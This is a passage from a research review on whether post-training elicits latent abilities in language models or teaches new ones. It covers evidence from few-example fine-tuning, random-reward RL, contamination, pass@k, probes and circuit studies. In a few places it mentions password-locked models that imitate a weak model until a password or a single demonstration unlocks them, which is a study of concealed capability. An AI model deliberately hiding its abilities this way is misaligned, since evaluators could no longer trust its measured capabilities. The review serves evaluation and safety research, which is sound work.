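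Only 53.6 percent of the solutions reached the right answer by the researchers' own grading, which suggests that the model was not learning mathematics from them in the ordinary sense. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to pick up the process of reasoning. They also raised its AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 without further training, by deleting the marker that ends its reasoning and inserting the word "Wait". Both findings fit the view that the training mainly got the model to reason for longer. But a model can learn valid steps from a solution that goes wrong at the end, so the errors don't rule out teaching.

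#### An older model on the same data

Ye and colleagues came closest to the comparison the rule of thumb requires. They trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an earlier model with the same architecture and number of weights, on the same 817 solutions. It then scored 10.0 percent on AIME and 60.4 percent on MATH500, both lower than Qwen2.5's scores before it saw any of the solutions, so the data alone can't produce LIMO's performance. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5's better pre-training data, especially in mathematics and code.

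The difference between the two models could have other explanations. The developers changed the later training as well as the pre-training between versions, and a better model may learn anything faster. The comparison also shows only that Qwen2.5 already had something useful before the fine-tuning, which could have been most of the skill or a good set of its components. Ye and colleagues write of "prerequisite knowledge", which is a weaker claim than saying the model could already solve contest problems.

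The paper's best evidence that training elicited a broad ability comes from tests unlike the training data. On problems from the 2024 Chinese High School Mathematics League, written in Chinese, the score rose from 27.3 to 75.4 percent, although none of the 817 training problems were in Chinese. Scores on graduate-level science questions rose from 48.0 to 66.7 percent. As in the password-lock experiments, such broad gains are hard to explain as something the model learned from the examples. The study with 29 reasoning traces supports the same conclusion, since it found large gains only in the biggest of three models.

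More data could also make the same model worse. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on 100,000 solutions from the NuminaMath collection, its AIME score fell from 16.5 to 6.5 percent. Someone who had tried only that dataset would have concluded that the model had no hidden ability in contest mathematics.

### One problem and many attempts

Wang and colleagues trained a base model on a single math problem. They filled each batch with copies of it, so the model made about a thousand attempts per step and earned a reward for each right final answer. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, as high as after training on 1,200 problems that included this one. Its test scores kept rising long after it had learned to solve the training problem almost every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability was already in the base model.

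One problem can't contain the methods for solving 500 others. But much of the improvement was in format, meaning whether the model gave its answer in the form the test expected. Correcting for format leaves only 8.6 of the 37.6 points, so about three-quarters of the gain came from teaching or eliciting a way of writing answers, not from better mathematics. The remaining 8.6 points are still a large gain from one problem.

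Every other model tested in the same experiment improved, though Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only a few points. None of these models is known to lack mathematical reasoning, so the comparison can't show how a model without it would have done.

### Rewards that contain no information

Much of such a gain may need no teaching. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with different rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH500 score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1. The random and wrong-answer rewards often did nothing for models from the Llama and OLMo families.

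Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen's habit of working through problems by writing Python code, without running it. Its answers are more accurate when they use code. The training algorithm tends to make a model's frequent behaviours more frequent even when rewards are random, and the share of answers that used code rose from 65 to over 90 percent. Models without such a helpful habit have nothing comparable for the algorithm to amplify.

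This makes random rewards a useful control for reinforcement learning. Any improvement they produce was certainly elicited, so a gain from correct rewards is evidence of teaching only to the extent that it exceeds the gain from random ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The random-reward result also means that if a method works only on Qwen, its success may be due more to Qwen's particular properties than to those of language models in general.

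#### Problems the model had already seen

Qwen may also have memorized some of the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem and asked it to continue. It completed 54.6 percent of them word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent. Qwen completed none of the problems in a set published after Qwen2.5's release.

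Wu and colleagues then built a clean test from long, randomly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards still improved Qwen on this test, but random and wrong rewards did not. The benefit of random and wrong rewards therefore seems to depend on test problems like those the model had already seen.

Even with contamination of this kind, the fast gains may still have been elicited rather than taught. If a model has memorised solutions and training makes it recall them more often, the training has elicited a latent memory of particular problems, not an ability to solve new ones. An evaluator who reads the fast learning as a sign of hidden skill would then be mistaking that memory for skill.

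The models behind s1 and LIMO come from the same Qwen2.5 family, so their MATH500 scores are suspect. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the tests, but this doesn't change what the model saw in pre-training. AIME 2024 took place several months before Qwen2.5 came out, so its problems may have been in the pre-training data too. The Chinese league problems are safer because Ye and colleagues chose recent examinations to avoid contamination. The gain on those problems was larger than on either American test.

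### How few weights are enough

Instead of limiting the examples, researchers can limit how much of the model they change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, which Donoway and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, measures the share of the possible improvement that a restricted training run achieves:

share recovered = (score after restricted training − score before) ÷ (score after full fine-tuning − score before)

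The results mentioned earlier are shares of this kind. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50 percent, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that the share recovered follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve as the number of trained weights increases. The pattern held across tasks, model families and sizes, and also when reasoning models had more computation for each answer.

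Suppose 100 weights recover half of the gap and 10,000 recover 95 percent. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of weights, 10 weights would recover about 19 percent and 1,000 about 81 percent. Such a curve has no obvious point where elicitation ends.

The researchers chose the weights at random, so they did not have to find where the ability was stored. Small changes almost anywhere could bring it out. The amount of information also agrees with other work. The 4,358-bit program that raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent is about as long as 272 weights at 16 bits each, and *Bits That Count* reports that in many cases a few bits are enough to unlock a large part of a model's performance.

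However, a model can recover half of the gap without recovering half of an ability. In the one-problem experiment, format accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement. On a task like that, a handful of weights could recover 50 percent by correcting the format without changing the model's reasoning. Scoring only the answers would help to separate format from reasoning, and so would a control task such as an invented code. If 100 weights recovered half of the gap on that task as well, the 50 percent figure would be weak evidence of a latent ability.

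### Does reinforcement learning surface abilities or create them?

The single-problem and random-reward results belong to a wider dispute about reinforcement learning, which companies use to train their reasoning models. Much of it turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

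pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time almost always fails a test with one attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 47 percent with 64 attempts and 92 percent with 256. So by letting the base model try many times, researchers can look for a latent ability without training.

#### The case for surfacing

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provided the most influential evidence that reinforcement learning only surfaces abilities the base model already has. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), they found that the trained model does better when each model gets one attempt at a problem, but the base model does better when each gets hundreds. The base model can also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solves. On this view, training makes good solutions more frequent but reduces variety somewhat.

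High values of k can overstate a base model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,000 attempts about 63 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the base model's solutions to very hard problems, and found that most of those problems had at least one solution with correct reasoning. Guessing can't explain those cases, though it may still inflate the total number of problems counted as solved.

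*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) tests Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model that learned from one problem, without using very large k. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. It succeeded on 23.5 percent of single random attempts, so it already had a fair chance of solving many of the problems it had apparently failed.

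The intervention can be even smaller. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can do almost as well as the version trained by reinforcement learning if someone chooses just the first two tokens of its answer. Even with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, choosing two tokens provides at most about 34 bits of information, and no weights change. Two opening tokens surely count as a reasonable prompt, so wherever this works, the base model had the ability by the strictest definition in use.

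#### The case for creating

The best evidence on the other side comes from tasks that the base model can't do however often it tries. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The model learned to solve some kinds of problem that the original failed at every number of attempts tested. Earlier studies mostly used shorter runs and tasks the models already knew well, such as mathematics, so those studies may have had little chance of finding anything new.

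To control what the model knew, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that transform strings of letters and taught a model each one separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions then enabled the model to combine more than two, which it had not practised. Fine-tuning on the same problems without rewards did not have this effect. Because the functions were invented, the model can't have seen these combinations in pre-training. But it had certainly seen code that applies one function to the result of another, so the general idea of combining functions may have been latent even if the particular skill was not.

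In the September study, training for another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau also raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, even under lenient scoring that ignored format. The researchers describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger effect of formatting.

#### What the base model could reach

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, from May 2026, proposes to settle such cases by asking whether the base model could produce the behaviour within a stated budget of attempts, search and training. The budget is needed because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability above zero, so almost any solution is possible in principle. Making behaviour already within that budget more reliable would count as elicitation, and bringing new behaviour within it would count as creation.

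The paper shows why elicitation can look so much like creation. Many methods of reinforcement learning reward good answers but penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. For two possible answers a and b, the ideal result of such training is:

odds of a over b after = odds before × exp((reward of a − reward of b) ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts would then be right 96 percent of the time, while one that was right once in a million would be right only about 2 percent of the time. So a test score could rise from nearly zero to nearly perfect with no new ability, and a second model with the same initial score might hardly improve.

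The paper distinguishes four situations:

| Behaviour before training | What training has to do |
|---|---|
| The model produces it in ordinary use | Make it more consistent |
| It appears only in many attempts | Find the rare successes and make them common |
| It needs a series of unlikely steps | Preserve partial progress through search, tools or rewards for each step |
| The model never produces it | Bring in new information |

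The first two rows describe elicitation. In the third, according to the paper, reinforcement learning can help create an ability, although much of the credit goes to the search or tools used with the rewards. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be reporting their results correctly, because short runs on familiar mathematics mostly fall in the second row, while long runs on unfamiliar puzzles may reach the third.

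One drawback of the proposal, which the paper acknowledges, is that whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts are allowed. The same gain can count as creation with 64 attempts and as elicitation with 10,000. It also depends on having a way to recognise success. A base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts is almost useless unless the user can check the answers automatically.

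*What Outcome RL Buys* (October 2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. A base model often reaches its length limit before it gives an answer, and a test records this as a failure. The paper therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. By this standard, reinforcement learning mainly helps models finish and answer correctly more reliably, and it rarely lets them solve problems they couldn't solve before. Eight attempts are few, since a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time will fail all eight about two times in three. The test is therefore likely to overcount new knowledge, which strengthens the finding that such cases were rare.

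Hard problems may differ from easy ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares explanations of the gain on difficult competition problems by intervening on the base model as it works. It attributes the gain to a few decisions that the base model would not make. If a solution needs four such decisions and the base model makes each one correctly once in 50 times, it will complete the solution about once in six million attempts. Sampling whole solutions would then suggest that training had created the ability, even though examining the decisions one at a time would show that the base model could already make each of them.

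## Checking learning speed against other measurements of what a model knew

If a model learns a task quickly because it already had the ability, other measurements should detect that ability too. Researchers can look for it before training by sampling many answers from the model or reading its internal activity, and after training by examining what changed.

### Sampling answers before training

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested a model on facts it could hardly guess. The Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs of disease, gives every term a number. For example, ataxia (loss of coordination) is HP:0001251. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the numbers of 800 terms, 50 times each, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. If at least one of the 50 answers was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge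 of that term. The catalogue has 18,961 terms, so a model that picked valid numbers at random would meet this standard for only about one term in 380.

They then fine-tuned the model on all 800 terms for 20 epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch, they checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable next token.

| | Latent knowledge found | None found |
|---|---|---|
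| Average epochs until the answer was right | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Fastest gain in one epoch, percentage points | 21.1 (epoch 2) | 9.7 (epoch 4) |
| Learned by epoch 20, % | 98.4 | 69.7 |

The model learned terms faster when it had more latent knowledge of them. Among terms with some latent knowledge, those the model got right in at least 10 percent of the samples took an average of 1.0 epoch to learn, and the rest took 3.4.

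Learning speed and sampling agree well here, but whether the model eventually learned a term would have been a poor guide to whether it already knew it. The model learned 71.9 percent of the terms overall, which implies that it had latent knowledge of only about 8 percent of them. So roughly nine-tenths of the terms it learned had shown no sign of latent knowledge in the samples. Nobody can work out one term's number from the others, so the training data probably supplied most of these numbers.

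Well-known terms might be both easier to learn and more likely to turn up in the samples. To allow for this, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used a method from medical statistics to compare terms that appear equally often in medical papers and have equally many links to diseases in a curated database. The method gives a hazard ratio, which compares two groups of facts by the chance that a fact the model still gets wrong will become right in the next epoch. For the facts in the training data, latent knowledge had a hazard ratio of 2.72, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.98 to 3.73. If 5 percent of the remaining facts without latent knowledge became right in some epoch, about 13 percent of those with it would. The ratio is an average over the 20 epochs, because the effect changed during training.

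The ratio was much higher, at 13.67, for facts that were not in the training data. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong. This is evidence of transfer rather than learning speed. It is also limited, because the model got only 22 of the 379 terms right at any point, it had latent knowledge of about 40, and the interval for the ratio runs from 4.39 to 42.59.

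Fine-tuning may also have reordered the model's top candidate answers more than it brought out knowledge. Of the 43 Gene Ontology terms that the model got right at the start, 24 became wrong at some point, most of them outside the training data. Such reordering can move a half-known answer into first place because, unlike an unknown one, it already ranks near the top. A term also counted as a success if the model got it right after any epoch, even if it later got it wrong.

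Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sampled more thoroughly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they took the most probable answer and 16 random ones. They labelled a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. Then they fine-tuned the model on 6,142 facts, and in one version half of these were known and half unknown. The model did best on a separate set of questions after 5 to 10 epochs. By then it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By epoch 50 it had learned all the facts.

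This comparison avoids most of the problems with control models. The same model learned both kinds of fact in the same run, so its size, its general learning speed and the training settings can't explain the difference. Obscurity could still explain it, since the unknown facts probably concerned less familiar people and places, which could be harder to learn about anyway. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's adjustment for frequency makes it less likely that obscurity explains the whole difference.

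Gekhman and colleagues also checked their labels. If a fact is unknown to a model, fine-tuning on other facts shouldn't help the model state it. After such training, the models correctly answered at most 3.2 percent of the test questions labeled unknown. The labels identified unknown facts better than asking the model whether a proposed answer was true.

Their experiments suggest that an evaluator could also look for damage to unrelated knowledge as a sign of teaching, one that doesn't depend on learning speed. When they fine-tuned only on unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the original model had always got right fell from 95.6 percent at the best stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 epochs. When they fine-tuned on facts that the model sometimes got right, accuracy on those same questions fell only from 98.4 to 97.5 percent. The damage shows up only after long training, though,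 and they tested just one model, so nobody knows how general it is.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Sampling can miss knowledge that never appears in a model's outputs. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the model's internal activity without changing the model. Most probes are linear, meaning they can only use a weighted sum of the numbers in that activity.

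In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who someone is married to. They trained a linear probe on about 2,000 other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. By this measure, the probe found on average 40 percent more knowledge than scores based on the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

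For 9 percent of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Sampling 50 times, as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did, or 170 times would not have revealed this knowledge. Some of the facts that models learned slowly in the sampling studies may therefore not have been new to them.

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) compared probes with the results of fine-tuning. They took facts that a model might already know, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an arbitrary new name. Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on statements such as that the emblem of Paris in an imaginary novel shows a crab, without mentioning continents, and tested whether the model would also say that Munich's emblem shows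 a crab. Like the "Horizontal" and "Vertical" labels for tweets, these were new names for an existing grouping.

They did this for 70 relations, such as place to continent, and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Before any fine-tuning, they trained a linear probe to predict the original answer (for example, the continent) from 16 numbers that summarise the model's activity at the name of the place. They tested the probe on places that were not in its training data.

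Relations that the probe could read well also transferred well after fine-tuning, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for the number of possible answers, the number of training examples, how common the subjects were in pre-training text, and how well the original model could state the original facts. The last of these was a weaker predictor of transfer, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74, which dropped to between 0.40 and 0.58 among equally readable relations.

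Mehri and Schütze call a fact inert if a model can state it but can't build on it in a new task. Inert facts are a problem for anyone who judges what a model knew by how fast it learns during fine-tuning. A model may name continents reliably and still seem to be learning as if it had no knowledge of them when the training data replaces their names with words like "crab" and "zebra".

The study measures how far the training transferred. Every model had learned all its training examples by the end of 20 epochs, and Mehri and Schütze do not compare how quickly they did so. The probe was also of limited use in explaining individual mistakes. When a model wrongly paired Munich with a zebra, for example, they checked whether Asia was among the probe's top three choices for Munich. Errors that matched the probe's top three in this way made up 21.5 percent of 37,571 errors, compared with 8.8 percent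 when they shuffled the errors, so most of the mistakes had some other source.

### Looking at what the training changed

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain and colleagues used tasks simple enough that they could trace how a model performed them. They built some models without training, using a tool that translates a short program directly into weights, and trained others to count letters in artificial strings.

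In the main experiment, a model that could count several letters received further training on counting only the letter b. In some versions of the training data, every string had exactly one more b than a. A model could therefore count the a's and add one, and models that had rarely practised counting b's did so. They failed on strings without the pattern and stopped giving correct counts of a's when asked.

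The model had kept the ability to count a's. Removing 5 to 15 neurons made it count them again, and a linear probe could recover the number of a's from the model's activity. Jain and colleagues call the small addition from fine-tuning a "wrapper" around the old ability. Gentle training produced the clearest wrappers, while a higher learning rate sometimes changed the underlying computation as well.

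Jain and colleagues then retrained the models to count a's and compared them with a control model that had learned to count b's but not a's. Models that had practised b's enough in pre-training recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps, while the control took 4,500. So far, learning speed and inspection agree, although hundreds of steps is more than the "few gradient steps" their summary mentions.

Models that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000 steps, only a third fewer than the control. Removing a few neurons showed that their ability was almost entirely intact, but the learning curves alone would have given an evaluator only weak evidence of it.

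Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that write simple children's stories. They trained models to include plot twists, fine-tuned them in several ways to leave twists out, and then trained them to put twists back in. Within 30 to 300 steps, the loss fell to a level that a control with no twists in its pre-training never reached. The stories the models wrote are weaker evidence. Two of the fine-tuned models started with twists in 12 percent of their stories, the same as the control, and after 30 steps reached 44 and 56 percent, compared with 31 for the control. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per figure, so the difference between 44 and 31 percent may be only two stories.

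#### Old circuits and new ones

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B, a full-sized language model, keeps track of objects. A prompt puts seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F" and so on), and the model must then say what one of the boxes contains. The researchers found a circuit, a group of components that do the task together. It consisted of 72 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. They tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of every other head with its average.

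| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, % | Accuracy with only the 72 heads, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, training every weight | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored close to zero. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism that Llama-7B already had. When they copied the activity of one group of heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B, Llama-7B did the task as well as the arithmetic models. Training on sums is also very unlikely to have taught a model to keep track of boxes.

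The 72 original heads account for 88 or 89 percent of the arithmetic models' accuracy, but that figure includes what Llama-7B could do before fine-tuning. Those models gained 16 points, and the original heads supply only 6 or 7 of them on their own. The rest depends on other heads, and the circuits that Prakash and colleagues found in the arithmetic models had 175 heads. The additional heads performed the same functions as the original ones, so whether to call this an old mechanism or an extended one is partly a choice of wording.

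Llama-7B's ability wasn't hidden before fine-tuning, since it scored 66 percent and guessing would score 14. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that findings like this one may not apply to tasks that a model does badly. They fine-tuned three models on arithmetic problems that the models did badly, with thousands of examples for most tasks. The components in each circuit stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. They conclude that fine-tuning formed new circuits.

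The two studies loosely fit the rule of thumb, because training reused what the model already had for tasks it could do and rewired the model for tasks it couldn't. But neither study compares learning curves with those of a control, so neither shows that the tasks that involved rewiring took longer to learn. Finding a circuit also doesn't prove that a model has an ability. Wang and colleagues found circuits before fine-tuning too, and those circuits reproduced most of the behaviour of models that usually got the answer wrong. The circuits were more stable than those in a random network when the test problems changed, so pre-training had evidently built some structure, though not yet the ability to do the sums.

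In many cases, fine-tuning probably both elicits an ability and teaches something new. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a related model fine-tuned for cybersecurity decide whether to block commands in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. Both models used much the same circuit, but fine-tuning had concentrated the decision in fewer attention heads and added associations between particular words and the decision to block. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists other recent studies in which post-training mostly reused existing mechanisms, including one on getting models to rely on the text in their prompts.

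### How independent are the checks?

Sampling and learning speed both depend on the probability that the model gives the right answer before training, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If that probability is 1 in 50, the answer will probably turn up in 50 samples, and the model's loss on the first training example is 5.6 bits. If it is 1 in 100,000, 50 samples will almost certainly miss the answer, the loss is 16.6 bits, and fine-tuning has to raise the probability much more before the answer becomes the most probable one. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi explain their results in much the same way, suggesting that latent knowledge gives the model a head start.

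Sampling and learning speed can still give different results about what a model knew. Password-locked models that imitate a weak model rarely produce a good solution without the password, yet one demonstration is often enough to unlock them. Unlocking is a single change that affects every answer at once, whereas a fact about one disease has to become more probable by itself. This difference may be why sampling predicts learning speed better for facts than for skills.

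Probes raise a different problem, because a probe is itself a small trained model and may learn the task from its own training examples. The probe in Mehri and Schütze's study comes close to doing this. It learned to sort places into groups named after continents, but it would have made the same predictions if the groups had been named after animals, because a classifier doesn't use the meanings of its labels. Its score therefore measures how well a very small learner picks up the new task from the model's frozen activity, much like the oLMpics tests in which Talmor and colleagues trained only the head. Knowing that a small learner's success predicts a large one's is useful, but it isn't separate evidence of what the model knew.

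*Inside-Out* is less open to the objection. Its training questions were about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Knowing whom one person married or who wrote one book doesn't reveal the answer for another person or book, so the probe must have used something already in the model. It might have used general signs of plausibility, such as two names from the same country, rather than knowledge of the particular couple.

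A probe needs controls for the same reason that fine-tuning does. In the story-writing experiment, Jain and colleagues also trained probes for detecting twists on the model that had never been trained on twists, and those probes were right more than 80 percent of the time. Without that comparison, a score of 85 percent on another model would have looked like strong evidence. Researchers can also plot how many examples a probe needs, and Whitney and colleagues designed surplus description length for this purpose.

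Jain and colleagues define a model as possessing an ability if a linear readout from one of its layers gives the right answers. This definition guarantees agreement with a linear probe, so a linear probe can't test the definition.

Removing neurons is a more independent check because it adds nothing to the model. Researchers use labelled examples to choose which neurons to remove, but the choice contains little information. Picking 15 neurons out of 10,000 takes about 160 bits, and deleting parts of a network seems unlikely to build a letter counter that wasn't there. However, researchers have to know roughly what they are looking for, which is possible for counting letters but not yet for designing a pathogen.

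Researchers could use the hidden facts in *Inside-Out* to test whether learning speed reveals what a model already knew. They could fine-tune a model on the answers that the probe ranked first but that never appeared in 1,000 samples, mixed with equally obscure facts that neither the probe nor sampling detected. If the model learned the hidden facts faster, learning speed would be detecting knowledge that sampling misses. If it learned both equally slowly, slow learning would be poor evidence that a fact was new to the model.
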